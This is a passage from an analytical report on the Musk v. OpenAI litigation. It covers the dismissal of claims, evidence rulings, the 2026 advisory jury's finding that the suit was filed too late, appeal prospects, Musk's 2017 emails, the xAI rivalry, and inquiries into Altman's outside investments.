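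Musk's lead lawyer at the time, Marc Toberoff, accepted the offer of an early trial. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* quotes a statement in which he said he looked forward to a jury confirming that Altman had taken charitable gifts knowing they were not for "his own enrichment". The accusation of personal gain had already moved from the self-dealing count to the trust claim.

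### The end of the derivative claims

Two derivative claims remained, Counts XXII and XXIV, for breach of a director's duty and for aiding and abetting it. Gonzalez Rogers (2025), in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, dismissed both on 1 May "for the same reasons" as the self-dealing count. She let Musk rewrite several other claims, including racketeering, but not the derivative ones, so the complaint he filed later that month contained no claim on the nonprofit's behalf.

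The order also released Rob Bonta, the Attorney General, from the case. The judge found his request to dismiss the claim against him moot because the only count that involved him was no longer in the case. Musk and Zilis had also asked Bonta for relator status, but he had not replied by March. He could have brought the self-dealing claim on his own or allowed others to bring it, but he had done neither.

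Musk's personal claims fared better. Gonzalez Rogers let the fraud claim proceed on the allegation that Altman and Brockman had promised him a nonprofit while intending to build a business that would enrich them. OpenAI later sought summary judgment on four counts: charitable trust, fraud, constructive fraud (a breach of a duty of trust that misleads someone) and unjust enrichment. Gonzalez Rogers sent the case to trial in January 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, she ruled that Musk could enforce conditions on his gifts even though $38 million of the money had passed through an intermediary.

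Musk then dropped the fraud claims himself. On 24 April, three days before jury selection, the judge granted his request to streamline the case, which left two of the 26 claims from November 2024, Fortune (2026) reported. The two were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Musk sought up to $134 billion for OpenAI's charitable arm and the removal of Altman and Brockman from their posts. The derivative claims would also have sent money to the charity, but he based this demand on his rights as a donor.

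### Conflict evidence at the trial

Since no self-dealing count remained, Musk's lawyers needed another reason to question Altman about Helion, Reddit and Stripe. His investments were relevant to whether jurors should believe him and to whether he had pursued private gain while running a charity. They were less relevant to unjust enrichment, which AI Law Wiki describes as a claim about the equity and pay that Altman and Brockman received as OpenAI moved away from its nonprofit form. That claim fitted Brockman much better than Altman, because Brockman had a far larger stake in OpenAI. Altman's outside holdings were the most visible evidence that he had done well, but it is hard to trace a gain on Reddit shares in 2024 to money that Musk gave before 2021.

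Gonzalez Rogers set limits on the evidence in the District Court's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), issued on 25 March. OpenAI had filed two motions to exclude evidence, one about Musk's expert on AI safety and the other about news articles and social media posts. Neither was directed at Altman's investments, so the order contains no ruling on them as a subject. Several of her decisions still affected how each side could use the conflict evidence:

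- **The WilmerHale review.** OpenAI's witnesses could say that the company had consulted lawyers about Altman's dismissal in 2023. They could not tell jurors that a prominent firm had investigated independently, so OpenAI could not use the review to vouch for him.
- **Press reports.** A Wall Street Journal article about Altman's removal was hearsay. Musk could not bring it in through a deposition in which Tasha McCauley, a former director, answered questions about quoted passages.
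- **The former directors' own words.** Musk's lawyers could use testimony about an Economist article that McCauley and Toner had written themselves.
- **The Attorneys General.** OpenAI's witnesses could mention talks with the California and Delaware offices about its restructuring, but not that neither office had objected.
- **Musk's interests.** His ownership of xAI was "highly relevant" to his credibility and financial incentives, though the judge would not allow a trial within the trial about that company.

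These rulings disadvantaged both sides. Much of what the public knew about Altman's conflicts came from newspapers, and Musk's lawyers had to obtain it again from witnesses under oath. That made Altman's answers on 12 May more important. OpenAI could not use two outside reviews that jurors might have taken as exoneration. Other testimony about Altman's honesty did not concern investments. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said in a video deposition that he had been deceptive with senior leaders, though she said she had wanted him to stay as chief executive.

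### The verdict on timing

OpenAI had long argued that Musk sued too late. It told the judge in 2025 that the three-year limit for fraud claims had started to run in 2019, when Altman disclosed the first for-profit entity to Musk in an email. She declined to dismiss the claim on that basis because the email did not concern the nonprofit itself and the record did not contain enough evidence to settle the matter. In *Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026), she left the jury to decide whether Musk had filed each claim in time.

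The jury was advisory, so its verdict did not bind Judge Gonzalez Rogers. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had filed both claims too late. Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed the claims against OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft. The Decoder (2026) reported that she said a substantial amount of evidence supported the finding, and that the jurors had answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form. Musk had told the court that he concluded in 2023 that OpenAI was becoming a for-profit venture. He sued the following year, so the jurors presumably thought that he knew, or should have known, well before 2023.

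Musk responded that Altman and Brockman had plainly enriched themselves and that "the only question is WHEN they did it". The jury made no finding on enrichment. The verdict also does not establish that the self-dealing count was filed too late, because that count had its own time limits, which ran from each transaction. The Stripe contract was only 20 months old when the plaintiffs challenged it.

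### The prospects of an appeal

Musk announced on the day of the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* quotes his reason, that the ruling would set "a precedent to loot charities". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat, Vowing to Appeal* predicts that he will contest both the finding on timing and the dismissal.

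Press coverage up to early December 2026 does not make clear whether Musk has appealed or asked Gonzalez Rogers to reconsider. 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), a Chinese report of 26 November that draws on Reuters, mentions the May defeat but not an appeal. That is weak evidence that none exists, because the report is short and is about a different case, a competition suit that Musk's companies brought in Texas and that is due for trial in March 2027. The notice of appeal covered in MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) also belongs to a separate suit. A losing party in federal court normally has 30 days from final judgment to appeal. That period may have started late here, because the judge had put part of the case on hold in 2025 and a judgment that leaves claims open is not usually final.

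Winning on timing would revive only the charitable trust and unjust enrichment claims. To revive the self-dealing count, Musk would also have to get the March 2025 standing ruling overturned. That is possible in principle, because an appeal from a final judgment can reach earlier orders. The Ninth Circuit held in *Lacey v. Maricopa County* (2012) that if a judge dismisses a claim without permission to amend, plaintiffs need not repeat it in a later complaint to preserve it for appeal. Standing is also a question of law, so the appeal judges would not have to defer to the trial judge.

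The practical obstacles are larger. Zilis left the case in 2025, and without her Musk could challenge little beyond the early planning of the for-profit entities, even if the appeal judges accepted his reading of section 5710. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor, doubted that the courts would reach the substance of even the claims that went to trial, saying it was "not quite clear whether we ever will get to see them" (Syracuse University College of Law, *Professor Shubha Ghosh Weighs in on a Possible Appeal by Elon Musk*).

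The dismissal concerned only Musk and Zilis, so the people whom section 5233 authorises to sue do not need an appeal. If nobody filed a notice of the deals, a current OpenAI director would have three years to sue, with the Attorney General as a party. That deadline passed in March 2026 for the Stripe deal and falls in May 2027 for the Reddit contract. The Attorney General would have ten years, until 2033 for Stripe and 2034 for Reddit.

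## Musk's rivalry with OpenAI and how observers weighed the charge

OpenAI's main public answer to the lawsuit concerns Musk rather than the deals. OpenAI says he wanted to run it as a for-profit company, left when his co-founders refused, and sued after starting a competitor. It has published many of his emails to support this. The emails weaken Musk's account of his motives but contain almost nothing about Altman's investments.

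### What Musk proposed in 2017 and 2018

OpenAI released the first emails on 5 March 2024, five days after Musk's first suit, in *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024). It published a longer post, *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024), on 13 December, two weeks after the injunction motion. The court case made more emails public, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the emails from both OpenAI and the case.

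By early 2017 the founders believed they would need billions of dollars a year for computing power, far more than they expected to raise in donations. Musk had said in 2015 that OpenAI should announce $1 billion in funding and that he would cover whatever others did not. OpenAI says he gave less than $45 million. According to Brockman's notes of a July 2017 meeting, Musk said the nonprofit had been right early on but "may not be the right one now".

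Negotiations over a for-profit company began that August and lasted six weeks. Musk wanted to be its chief executive. Zilis, who acted as a go-between, told Brockman that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50 to 60 per cent. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", and on 15 September his wealth manager registered a corporation for the purpose. OpenAI also says Musk told them on a call that he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars, but its only evidence for this is its own recollection.

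On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that his terms could give him "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most valuable work. He broke off the talks nine minutes later. In early 2018 he proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, his car company. He forwarded an email suggesting that OpenAI use Tesla "as its cash cow" and called the idea "exactly right". The others rejected the merger, and he left the board that February.

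The full emails reflect somewhat better on Musk than OpenAI's summaries of them. After writing about his initial control, he added "but this will change quickly", and he expected to appoint only a quarter of a 16-member board. The December post also quotes his November 2015 advice that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. Its summary omits his reason, which was that Y Combinator stock alongside a nonprofit salary "muddies the alignment of incentives". So Musk was worried about mixed financial interests before OpenAI launched, although his solution was a for-profit company.

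Brockman and Sutskever had a similar worry about Musk. If OpenAI decided to buy the chip maker Cerebras, they expected the purchase to go through Tesla, which had a duty to its own shareholders. They also distrusted Altman and wrote that they did not understand why he wanted the title of chief executive so badly, but they did not mention Altman's investments.

### Musk's answers

The document that best supports Musk's case is his reply of 20 September 2017, in which he refused to keep funding OpenAI unless it firmly committed to remaining a nonprofit. Otherwise, he wrote, he was "a fool" providing "free funding for you to create a startup". He added that this was not an ultimatum to accept his earlier terms, which were no longer on offer. The reply supports his claim that his gifts came with a condition. It is weaker evidence that he cared about the nonprofit form for its own sake, since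 within five months he wanted Tesla, a listed company, to absorb OpenAI. He was probably willing to fund a charity or his own business, but not to donate to someone else's business.

Musk turned down equity in OpenAI's capped-profit company, which OpenAI says it offered him several times. When OpenAI sent him the announcement of that company in March 2019, he asked only that it make clear he had no financial interest in it. This weakens any suggestion that he was after a payout from OpenAI, but it also hurts him on timing, because it shows that he knew about the for-profit arm almost five years before he first sued.

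Shortly before the trial, Judge Gonzalez Rogers raised a concern that Musk would use it to enrich himself. MLex's *Musk pledges no direct financial benefit in US OpenAI case* (2026) reported that Musk promised to seek no award for himself, xAI or any fund he controlled. OpenAI had already accused him of changing his demands in a "legal ambush" and trying to "recast his public narrative", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accuses Musk of ‘Ambush’ as $100 Billion-Plus Trial Looms* (2026). Musk's promise covered only money, and xAI could still have gained a great deal if the court had removed Altman and Brockman, as he asked.

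### What xAI stood to gain

Musk incorporated xAI on 9 March 2023 and announced it that July. By November 2024 it was a plaintiff in the case. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes its lawyers' complaint about a "for-profit monopoly, one now specifically targeting xAI". It also reports OpenAI's response that the injunction would cripple OpenAI's business and benefit xAI.

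That response had some merit. The proposed ban on discouraging investment in competitors would have helped xAI raise money. Halting the restructuring could have cost OpenAI funding, since it later said that some recent investors could demand their money back, with interest, if it failed to simplify its capital structure. The ban on self-dealing could have interfered with OpenAI's access to electricity from Helion and text from Reddit, two things that AI companies compete for. xAI already had a source of text in Musk's social network X, which it acquired in March 2025.

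xAI was not a plaintiff on the self-dealing count, and any damages would have gone to the nonprofit. Its interest was in the injunction. On the funding claim, where its own interest was most direct, the evidence was thin: Law360 reported that xAI admitted it could not produce a declaration from a single investor to support its theory.

Musk's company xAI also sued OpenAI separately, accusing it of stealing trade secrets through a former xAI engineer, Xuechen Li. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case on 15 June 2026 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take anything, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). xAI had already amended its complaint once, and Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that Lin did not allow another amendment. xAI has appealed.

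A competition suit in Texas has gone better for Musk. In August 2025 X and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI over the integration of ChatGPT into Apple's devices, accusing them of conspiring to limit competition in AI and seeking billions of dollars. Judge Mark Pittman refused to dismiss the case that November without explaining why, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Apple Lose Bid to Toss Musk xAI Suit Over Competition* (2025). *Elon Musk's X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims* (Katz, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Musk's companies had resolved their claims against Apple but were continuing against OpenAI. By then xAI had become part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, under the name SpaceXAI. The court has since refused to show OpenAI the settlement, finding it irrelevant to the remaining case, as Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms* reports.

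Musk also has competition claims remaining in the California case. In *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*, Swift (2026) thought the trial had made them no easier to prove, because witnesses had said so much about how fiercely AI companies compete.

These suits make OpenAI's claim of a sustained campaign against it believable. But the Texas case has survived a motion to dismiss, so parts of the campaign may have merit.

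### The takeover bid and OpenAI's counterclaims

On 10 February 2025, six days after the injunction hearing, Musk's lawyer sent OpenAI's board an offer of $97.375 billion for the nonprofit's assets. The bidders were xAI and a group of investors, many of whom had invested in Musk's other companies. The board unanimously rejected the offer four days later.

In April, OpenAI filed counterclaims against Musk and xAI for unfair competition and interference with its business relationships. It called the bid a sham and asked for damages and an order against further attacks. The bid letter included no evidence of financing, and OpenAI said the bidders had not examined its business. OpenAI traced the odd price to 974 Praf, a character in a novel by Iain Banks. One of the bidders, Ron Baron, said on television that he had committed only $5 million, and suggested that the aim was to get "behind the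 wall" at OpenAI through discovery, in which opponents in a lawsuit must hand over documents. OpenAI quoted writers at Axios, The Economist and The Guardian who saw the offer as a way to disrupt its plans.

OpenAI also said that Musk's personal lawyer had demanded confidential records earlier, in the spring of 2023. The lawyer said that Musk, as a former donor and director, wanted to be sure Microsoft was not taking advantage of OpenAI. OpenAI alleged that the lawyer did not mention xAI, which Musk had incorporated weeks before.

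Musk's bid could still have served the charity by setting a minimum price for the nonprofit's interest in the business, which OpenAI's restructuring might have required someone to value. A charity giving up assets to a company run by insiders would normally want to know what others would pay, though OpenAI treated the offer as a harm. Musk's lawyers said he would withdraw it if OpenAI abandoned its for-profit plan. He may have wanted both to hurt a rival and to make the restructuring more expensive. Without proof of financing, however, the offer was weak evidence of what the assets were worth.

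Reuters' *Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI's harassment claims denied in court* (2025) reported that Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss the counterclaims on 12 August 2025. Mealey's *Musk Must Mount Fight Against UCL Counterclaims In OpenAI Suit, Judge Says* (2025) explains that litigation privilege, which protects statements connected with a lawsuit, did not protect Musk because she considered his publicity for the bid too far removed from courtroom advocacy. She did not find that the bid was a sham. The counterclaims were not part of the 2026 trial and remained open when it ended, and no ruling on them appears to have followed by early December.

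### Whether the rivalry weakens the self-dealing charge

The emails help show why Musk sued, what his co-founders had promised him and when he learned of the for-profit arm. They are much less useful for assessing Altman's deals, because most date from 2015 to 2018, before the alleged Rain AI agreement of 2019. They cannot show whether Altman told the directors about his stake in Helion or whether Reddit's price was fair. OpenAI's 127 paragraphs of counterclaims do not discuss Altman's outside investments either.

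The December post includes an exchange from October 2022 in which Altman asked Zilis, then an OpenAI director, how to answer a complaint from Musk. He then wrote to Musk that "I personally have no equity and never have". He gave the Senate much the same answer seven months later, and both times he left out his indirect interest through Y Combinator. The exchange shows Zilis helping Altman manage Musk two years before she joined Musk in suing Altman, but it does not show what she knew about Altman's other holdings.

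Musk's interest in xAI is a good reason to read his filings closely, and they contain overstatements, such as the motion's much higher estimate of Altman's gain from the Reddit deal. Claims like this deserve less weight when nothing else supports them.

Altman confirmed his large stakes in Helion and Stripe under oath, and his Reddit holding appeared in securities filings, so the evidence for these holdings does not depend on Musk's honesty. A deal that a director hid from the board would be just as improper if a competitor exposed it. Competitors can be useful because they have the money and incentive to investigate, while an employee or fellow director may have neither. But they might also use charity law to obstruct a rival. California guards against that by limiting who can sue, so the judge never had to decide whether Musk's motives undermined the charge.

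### How observers judged the two sides

After the verdict, William Savitt, who led OpenAI's defence, said the case was the work of a competitor who had not got his way. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, called the decision "technical" because the jury had not decided the substance of Musk's allegations. Both remarks appear in Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*. Molo was right that the jury had not ruled on the substance, and Savitt's description of Musk could be accurate even if some of the allegations were true.

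James Rubinowitz, a New York lawyer who lectures at Cardozo School of Law on the use of AI in lawsuits, was unimpressed by the outcome for either side. "The whole thing ended on a calendar," he wrote. He thought OpenAI had won but left "the worst documentary evidence about its governance" in the public record. He was criticising OpenAI's governance in general and did not suggest that any particular deal was unlawful.

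TechInformed's *Elon Musk suddenly drops lawsuit against OpenAI* repeats a 2024 comment by David Hoffman, a contract law expert at the University of Pennsylvania, that lawsuits of this kind can "air a lot of dirty laundry" and distract a company from its daily work. A competitor might welcome both effects, even when the embarrassing claims are true.

Joe Dworetzky, who covered the trial for Bay City News, found many reasons to distrust both sides. Musk, the world's richest person, was criticising others for getting rich from AI. He argued that AI was safest in a nonprofit, yet he had tried to buy OpenAI's assets with a group of for-profit investors and was developing AI at a company he controlled. Brockman testified that the mission came first, but he had written in his journal about how to make a billion dollars.

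Dworetzky saw little prospect that the nonprofit would overrule the for-profit company beneath it, because the two now have the same directors except for one person. This overlap makes it harder to rely on the nonprofit's board as an independent check on the company's chief executive, but it does not breach the self-dealing rule in section 5233 unless the shared directors have a financial interest in a deal.

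### Inquiries by Congress, state officials and advocacy groups

Some critics raised concerns about OpenAI's governance independently of Musk. In January 2024, weeks before his first lawsuit, the consumer group Public Citizen asked Attorney General Bonta to investigate whether the nonprofit was still acting as a charity or was under the influence of its for-profit arm. That August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Democrats, asked Altman about OpenAI's protections for whistleblowers and against conflicts of interest. Neither request could have relied on the trial, and Warren was not an ally of Musk's. But both concerned OpenAI's safeguards in general, so they give only limited support to the specific charges he made that November.

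The House Oversight Committee's letter of 8 May 2026, which asked about Altman's conflicts of interest, was much more specific. The committee sent it during the trial but four days before Altman testified, so it did not yet have his sworn account of Helion, Reddit and Stripe. It relied on reporting by The Wall Street Journal for the proposed Helion investment and the former directors' worries. The letter therefore shows that Congress took the reports seriously, but it does not independently confirm them.

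Ten Republican state attorneys general took their concerns to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that reviews companies' prospectuses. The SEC can press OpenAI to tell investors about executives' holdings and related-party transactions. It does not enforce California charity law, and section 5233 does not let other states' attorneys general sue. The SEC's review could therefore reveal more about the deals without settling whether they wronged the nonprofit.

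Politics may have influenced both efforts. Republicans controlled the House committee, and Musk had spent heavily to elect Republicans in 2024 before working for the Trump administration in 2025. That history is a reason to read the letters cautiously, but it does not show that Musk prompted them. As of early December 2026, neither the committee nor the SEC appears to have published a finding on Altman's deals.
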